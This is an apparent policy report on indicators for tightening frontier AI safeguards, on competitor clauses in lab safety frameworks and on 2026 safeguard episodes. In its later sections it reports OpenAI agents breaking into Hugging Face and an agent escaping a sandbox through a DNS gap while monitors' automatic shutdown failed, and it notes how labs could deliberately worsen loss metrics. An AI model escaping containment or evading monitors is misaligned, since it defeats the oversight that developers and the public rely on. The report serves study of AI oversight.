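Per-token loss is not comparable between labs that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and makes Anthropic's models appear more advanced. In a hypothetical case, two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one lab divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67.

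OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and they seem to be right. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score, and Ivanov's figures include a similar adjustment. OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its published series does not correct for the change. Choosing the text is harder, because labs would need a shared sample that none of them had trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that OpenAI tested the models on code, which recent training emphasises, though Ivanov found that using web text instead made little difference for open-weight models. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

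A lab that wanted to appear less advanced could easily cheat. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Less obvious tricks could raise the loss a little while leaving the model almost as useful. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, though he accepts that a lab could easily worsen it on purpose on a known dataset. An authority could make cheating harder by keeping its test text secret and running the test itself on the model a lab actually uses.

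### Which acceleration counts

The measures give different dates for the surge:

| Measure | When progress sped up | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model from any lab | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Epoch's WeirdML V2 index | No acceleration | |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

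In 2024 the ECI sped up while OpenAI's loss barely moved. In early 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, Techkoll reports. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Progress in that skill raises benchmark scores with little change in loss. An authority that tightened safeguards whenever any of these measures sped up would have done so in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while one that waited for all of them to speed up together would never have done so.

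The sharp break in OpenAI's loss may not reflect faster research either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then began releasing the results of that delayed work together around March 2026. Anthropic's loss curve gives this some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also began falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two labs used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up. Extra safeguards could still be reasonable, because testers would face a much stronger model at short notice, but the authority could expect to need them for less time.

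There is a similar argument about the increase at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest thing so far to a bank examiner's visit. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers.

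METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained from large-scale RL at different times. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's came later and was about the same size. dprkay (2026) redrew the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well.

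An authority would want to know which of these explanations is right before deciding how long to keep safeguards tight. A one-off gain from a new training method eventually runs out, but if AI is speeding up AI research, each gain makes the next one come sooner. METR could not determine which was happening after eleven weeks with far more access than outsiders usually get, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published its estimate 13 months after the change it describes.

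### How close the race is

There is no official measure of race intensity, but Epoch's scores and model release dates can be used to make a rough one. The table compares the best released models of the two leading labs at the end of each year. It converts the gap in scores into time using a rate of 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov gives as Epoch's estimate of how fast frontier scores rise.

| End of year | Leading lab | Second lab | Gap in points | Gap in time |
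|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI (142.3) | Anthropic (134.1) | 8.2 | About 6 months |
| 2025 | Google (154.0) | OpenAI (152.0) | 2.0 | About 6 weeks |

By this measure the race became much closer in 2025. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead tempts labs to neglect safety. But a gap of two points is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Google's score could be anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4 and OpenAI's from 149.0 to 157.0, so OpenAI may have been ahead. The indicator is therefore least precise when the race is closest. A regulator would do little extra harm by publishing the indicator, since Epoch's scores are already public and the labs can make the same calculation.

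The race did not speed up in 2025, however, when measured by the time between record-setting releases. In Epoch's data, new models set a record for the best score on one date in 2023, six dates in 2024 and six in 2025. That is about one record every two months in both 2024 and 2025.

Counting all major releases would make the pace look faster, but labs decide what counts as a new model, so a lab could change this indicator by renaming an update. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and gained 0.25 points, while GPT-5.2 came only 28 days after that and gained 1.8. Late 2025 does look like a real burst of competition, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four flagship models in the four weeks from 13 November. But each lab had begun work on its model well before its rivals' releases, so it is unclear from the dates how much the labs were reacting to one another.

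Testing time before release would be closer to what an authority wants to know, because testing is itself a safeguard that competition can erode. Measuring it requires a common definition, which is hard to agree on because labs test a model repeatedly during training. A lab could count from its first tests of an early version and then change the model substantially before release. It could also keep the number of days constant while assigning fewer testers. Mehta's weighted testing hours would count effort and access instead of days.

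Outside testers need at least one to two weeks with a model to complete a single METR time-horizon evaluation, so that period can serve as a minimum standard for access before release. The delay between a model's release and METR's published result is public, but it is not a reliable measure of a lab's haste, because METR has limited capacity and a long delay may only mean that its staff were busy.

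These figures all describe released models. A lab's strongest model is often internal, so an authority would need confidential reports to measure the gap that matters.

### How far AI has spread

Deployment is worth tracking because a fault does more damage when more people rely on the faulty system and fewer of them check its work. The number of tokens that models process is an imperfect measure of use, although it is the obvious one because providers already charge by the token. Zhu found that reasoning models raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell, so total tokens can rise sharply even if people give AI no more work. Completed tasks or active users would be better measures, though only the providers have those figures and they may define them differently.

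Measures of AI autonomy differ between tests and real use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the projected lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed, and the gap was growing. METR (2026) had already found that task-length horizons vary greatly by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

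Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. That is a good reason not to use METR's horizons to measure how much autonomy deployed agents have, but it is less reassuring about how dangerous agents could be. Real research is messy, while METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Many cyberattacks also have a clear criterion for success, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. An agent that is unreliable as a research assistant could still be good at breaking in. An authority would therefore need to track both what agents can do in tests and how much freedom users give them in deployment.

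Dependence on a few models is easier to calculate, provided that the authority has the right data. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small suppliers. Suppose three companies handle 50%, 30% and 20% of AI use in hospitals. The result is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

If the two larger companies build their products on the same underlying model, a single fault could reach 80% of use. The sum of squared shares is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, although the market looks just as competitive to customers.

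Zhu's price data cover 3,208 models from 86 providers, but that count may overstate the market's diversity because it does not show how many people use each product or which products share a base model. Companies have some reason to hide a shared base model, since a product built on someone else's model may look less valuable. Bank supervisors can require banks to report how much they lend to one another, and an AI authority would need a similar power to find out which model each product runs on. Until some authority collects these figures, deployment is a weaker basis for a moving requirement than capability is.

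### A reading for July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's two fitted lines make it possible to calculate what an indicator based on pretraining loss would have shown beforehand. Suppose an authority measured the fall in OpenAI's loss over the previous twelve months, and that the faster pace began at the start of February. On 1 July the period would have contained seven months at the old pace and five at the new one:

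(7/12 × 0.022) + (5/12 × 0.156) ≈ 0.078.

| Date of reading | Fall in loss over 12 months | Relative to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | 0.022 | 1.0 times |
| 1 April 2026 | 0.044 | 2.0 times |
| 1 July 2026 | 0.078 | 3.5 times |
| 1 October 2026 | 0.111 | 5.1 times |

This looks like a clear warning. If an authority had set its threshold at twice the old pace, the indicator would have reached it three months before July, early enough to tighten isolation. Starting the faster pace at the end of February instead lowers the July reading to about 0.067, still three times the old pace.

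But no authority could have acted on that reading, because OpenAI did not publish the data until 22 November, almost five months after 1 July. Pachocki said the company had hesitated because competitors can see from the figures where it stands. Voluntary publication is therefore likely to be late or selective, so an authority would need legal power to obtain loss figures as soon as each model finished pretraining.

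Timely data would not have been enough either, because the trend that looks obvious now was uncertain when officials would have needed it, as with the credit gap. METR chose February as the breakpoint after seeing the whole series, which includes models from later in the year. Thirteen models since GPT-3.5 is only about one every four months, so in the spring an authority would have had one or two new results to judge by, and those might not have looked alarming. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI had released in February 2025. An authority watching for new record lows could have concluded that pretraining had made no progress in more than a year.

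The break-in is also weak evidence about whether the indicator works. With a threshold of twice the old pace, the signal would have been on for the last nine months of 2026, so an incident on a random date that year would have had a 75% chance of counting as a successful prediction. Nobody had chosen the indicator or the threshold before the break-in, and faster progress in predicting code may have been unrelated to what the agents did.

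No one yet knows whether any of these indicators predicts harm. Testing them would require a dated list of incidents graded by severity, along with each indicator's readings as they stood at the time. The list would be hard to compile fairly, because closer scrutiny uncovers more incidents even if AI has become no more dangerous. Capability and use have also grown almost without interruption. If incidents become more common too, nearly any rising indicator will appear to predict them, whether the cause is the speed of progress, the power of the models or the number of people using them. To separate the effects of speed and power, researchers would need data from a period when models were already highly capable but progress was slow, and there has hardly been one.

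## Company policies that loosen when rivals have weaker safeguards

Some AI companies already have written policies that let them loosen their safeguards when a rival is less careful. At least six of thirteen published safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the London research group GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). If a close race tempts one developer to cut safeguards, clauses like these could lead others to cut theirs, which would make safeguards procyclical.

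### Risk compared with what

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Companies often use marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and little data exists for estimating the total. The baseline can be what people could do without AI, the models available in some past year, or the company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think the approach is generally sensible. Transport regulators in Europe similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

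Marginal risk means something different when the baseline is a rival's current model rather than a world without AI. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with either of two equally capable, unprotected models. Each model adds one percentage point compared with no AI, but nothing compared with the other model. Both companies could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have raised the attacker's chances by half.

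This use of marginal risk is unusual. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they found is in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

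### What the 2025 policies allowed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a much broader clause. Under the new clause, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

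OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, had no such clause. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high- or critical-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

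Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, which says it may adjust its security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also considers its recommended levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

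The other three companies are Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model, so two equally dangerous models could each keep the other from being classed as critically dangerous. Microsoft compares its models with tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools "such as internet search", which might or might not include rival models. GovAI's count of six therefore includes some companies whose wording only implies a comparison with competitors.

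All six adopted this language between October 2024 and April 2025, soon after the acceleration in capabilities that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. The timing is consistent with policies loosening as competition intensifies, but it is weak evidence because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no earlier frameworks to loosen.

### Anthropic's policy now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the 2025 clause on lowering safeguards. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

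The rewrite also removed a larger promise to pause or delay more capable models if their abilities exceeded what the company's safety controls could handle. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

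The 2025 version of Anthropic's previous policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, and lower requirements would have given it less reason to pause. The policy was therefore less firm than Anthropic now suggests when it describes it as requiring acceptable levels of risk whatever other developers did.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the most demanding measures are now only recommendations, including security strong enough to keep well-funded attackers from stealing a model's weights.

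Competitors can still affect Anthropic's decisions. If the company judges that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

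An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
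| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating AI research, and seems likely to speed up further. So the first two commitments depend partly on the speed of progress, as a countercyclical buffer would.

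The three commitments also weaken as the race gets closer. Anthropic promises to delay when it is far ahead, but the promise lapses when a rival catches up. In a close race against careless rivals, none of the commitments requires a delay. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to the company when competitive pressure is highest. The second and third commitments could at least strengthen safeguards, which the 2025 clause could not.

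Outside reactions were mixed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he preferred that it abandon them openly rather than break them silently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records a "rather negative" initial reaction, but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

### OpenAI's rules now

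OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one reason was that a new model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

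OpenAI kept using the framework during the rewrite. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify Astra as the company's first model at the critical level, which required stronger safeguards. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices.

The rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, provide for sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These add to OpenAI's safeguards, but it is unclear whether the rewritten Preparedness Framework will keep the clause on competitors.

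### The companies' defence

Companies defend these policies by pointing out that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on leading models, which could leave the world less safe than if it had kept going.

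OpenAI makes a similar argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and describes OpenAI's own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage.

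Safeguards also take time and money, although none of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause. Williams and colleagues note that a good safety record can also help a company by attracting customers and staff and preparing it for future regulation.

The defence of these policies is most convincing for security against theft when an equally capable model is free to download. A terrorist who can get that model has little reason to steal a protected one, so extra security protects almost nobody. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison with open models when setting security measures. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

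The argument about pace is also reasonable, but it justifies less loosening than the 2025 clauses allowed. A long pause can make a company fall behind its rivals. Misuse filters and isolation during tests usually slow a company less, so fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to drop them. In Gan's model, even one lab slowing down alone made a catastrophe less likely, though a common rule reduced the risk far more.

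Bank regulators faced the same problem with foreign lenders. They held those lenders to the local buffer rate, an arrangement called reciprocity, instead of letting domestic banks match the weakest of them. Both AI companies accept the equivalent conclusion. Anthropic thinks third parties should govern all relevant developers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among labs combined with government measures. If restraint works only when it is shared, that favors a common AI safety buffer over letting each company base its safeguards on its rivals'.

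### What a company would have to know

To use a competitor clause safely, a company must know that a rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold and that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that it can know either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter protections while still working out whether the model needed them. A company that is unsure about its own model will be even less sure about a rival's, because it may have only press releases and test results it can't compare with its own.

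Safeguards are even harder to observe. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and safeguards applied before release may not be visible in a model's behavior. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. They may overrate their own and underrate their rivals', especially if doing so would save them money.

OpenAI's 2025 clause requires rigorous confirmation before the company may loosen its safeguards, so they stay in place when the evidence is poor. Anthropic's 2026 appendix requires clear or strong evidence before the company's promise to delay applies, so with poor evidence the company may continue without delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. An AI authority should place the burden of proof on companies that want to loosen safeguards, as OpenAI's clause does.

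### Why matching a rival can raise total risk

A company could raise total risk by matching its rivals' weaker safeguards, even if it knew everything about those rivals. For misuse, the defence of matching depends on three assumptions: that an attacker knows which model is the least protected, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model, in which case weaker safeguards on that model help the attacker even if a more dangerous one exists elsewhere.

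The defence that a company is no worse than its rival is weakest for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a careless company has 100 million users and causes two serious accidents per million, while a careful one has 300 million users and causes one per million, together they cause 200 + 300 = 500 accidents. If the careful company then loosens its safeguards until its accident rate matches its rival's, the total rises by 60%, to 200 + 600 = 800.

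The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. If both escaped, they might share code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, so the combined danger could be more than double that from one model.

A company that weakened its safeguards might also be liable for any harm that followed. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all the owners liable. An AI company that recognised a risk and then reduced its protection because of a competitor could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

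### Three labs and a 5% allowance

Small concessions can also add up to a large one. Suppose that three labs each run a 1% yearly risk of a serious accident, and that each considers a 5% increase over the last lab's risk too small to matter. Lab A relaxes its safeguards until its risk is 1.05%. Lab B compares itself with Lab A and goes to 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10%. Lab C compares itself with Lab B and reaches 1.16%. With its next model, Lab A uses Lab C as its baseline, and the process continues:

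| Round of releases | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05% | 1.10% | 1.16% |
| Second | 1.22% | 1.28% | 1.34% |
| Third | 1.41% | 1.48% | 1.55% |
| Fifth | 1.89% | 1.98% | 2.08% |

After one round, Lab C's risk is almost 16% above where it started, although no lab accepted more than 5%. After five rounds it has doubled. Each decision looks harmless, so nobody may notice the trend unless someone tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned about this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

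A fixed baseline would stop the increase, because if every lab had to compare itself with the original 1%, none could go above 1.05%, no matter how many models it released.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would also break this chain, because Lab B's risk would have to stay below Lab A's. But it would not stop safeguards from dropping suddenly. If one careless lab ran a 3% risk, the promise alone would let every other lab rise to just under 3%. OpenAI's separate condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would have to prevent that, and the company itself would decide what counts as meaningful. A legal minimum for safeguards would limit both problems, because no lab could cite a rival as a reason to go below it.

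### What has happened so far

Neither GovAI's brief nor Anthropic's current policy records a company lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. The passages GovAI quotes from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't require an announcement, so those companies could use their clauses without outsiders learning of it.

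If Anthropic based a decision on marginal risk, it would have to disclose this in its regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. None of these claims is a comparison with rivals, though misaligned models are only one of the threats the company has to assess.

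Some safeguards have become stronger since the pause commitment ended. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

The clearest documented loosening is therefore in a company's promises rather than in the safeguards it runs. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause and named competition as a reason, which makes the change procyclical. The change did not immediately affect existing protections, but the commitment was meant for a future model too dangerous for the available safeguards. If Anthropic developed such a model, it would now be less constrained in deciding whether to pause.

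## What prompted tighter AI safeguards in 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it and other labs tightened several working safeguards later in the year. The trigger for each change matters because a countercyclical buffer responds to the state of the whole sector, while a lab may be reacting to an accident or to one unusually capable model.

### A restricted release in April

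On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had anything similar (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*).

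Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it judged its safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request looks risky, an older and weaker model answers it instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company set the classifiers cautiously, so they also flag harmless questions. Anthropic's original partners got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Mythos 5.

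Outsiders cannot easily judge whether nine weeks was long enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But if those testers could only send prompts, their work would count as 200 hours at most under Mehta's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

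This episode is still the closest any lab has come to releasing a buffer in an orderly way. Anthropic lifted its limits on access only when another safeguard was ready to replace them, and it gave defenders access first.

### A government order in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

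Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company subject to the order, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic later made both models available again.

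A bank authority that departs from its indicator has to explain why in public. The June directive came with no published reasons, so other labs could not tell what standard they had to meet. Anthropic objected that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases, because no lab can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

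### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI first slowed down because of an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed each job to decide what could safely resume. On 7 August, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down when it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

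On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

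OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all RL training and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Part of the system reads the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect a model's real aims, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

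The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both labs were delaying or limiting some releases, but neither was stopping.

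So a lab in a close race tightened its safeguards without waiting for its rivals, even though this set it back somewhat. This is evidence against the view that competition can only loosen safeguards, although the main pause was short and followed an embarrassing public failure.

### The September pause

The new precautions failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on a search task with what should have been access only to an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to ask a public chatbot for help.

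TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. The rules announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert.

OpenAI ended that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case (a structured argument that the work was safe) had relied on the model having no way onto the live internet, and on monitors catching it if it found one.

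Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and complete more adversarial testing. Training resumed on 1 October in offline environments. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension, starting from the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout, as 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment training rather than restarting the one that had escaped, even though the old run's rewards already penalised escapes of this kind.

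Stricter rules followed. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on a frontier model, though it said safety cases as rigorous as aviation's were still an aspiration. In November it published more specific rules, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under these rules, models train without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

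These measures sensibly fix what went wrong in September, but they protect less against a different kind of failure. The two OpenAI episodes also show the weakness of letting a lab decide when it is safe to resume. In August, OpenAI was restarting work step by step after checks, much as an AI authority should when it loosens a buffer, but it was still wrong about what its models could reach.

### Training data and outside evaluators

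The Chinese lab Moonshot built a tighter safeguard into Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot cannot relax this safeguard the way a regulator would relax a rule, because restoring the missing knowledge would take more training.

Anthropic's main change of the autumn was its commitment on 12 September to accept embedded evaluators, the outside inspectors that Amodei's essay called for. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Under the terms listed in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), the evaluators get desks, badges and laptops, and a contractual right to publish what they find. Anthropic may remove details that are sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

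Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and writes the contract, so Vonk considers the arrangement better than self-assessment but not yet independent. The evaluators had begun work by November, and OpenAI started a similar pilot that month with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

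Evaluators could support a buffer by checking confidential figures that an authority would need for a timely indicator, such as pretraining loss or the abilities of unreleased models. They do not isolate a model or slow a lab down.

### What the labs responded to

The six episodes had these triggers:

| Episode in 2026 | Who decided | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | One model's ability | New misuse filters, after nine weeks |
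| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government, then Anthropic | A reported jailbreak of one model | Anthropic restored access after the government's objection |
| Slowdown in RL, July and August | OpenAI | An incident, then one model's ability | Stronger isolation and monitoring; the main pause lasted two weeks |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic | An incident, and faster progress across the industry | Still in place |
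| Pause in training and testing, September | OpenAI | An incident | A fix, more testing and offline training, after 11 days at most |
| Removal of cyberattack material, October | Moonshot | One model's ability | Built into the model |

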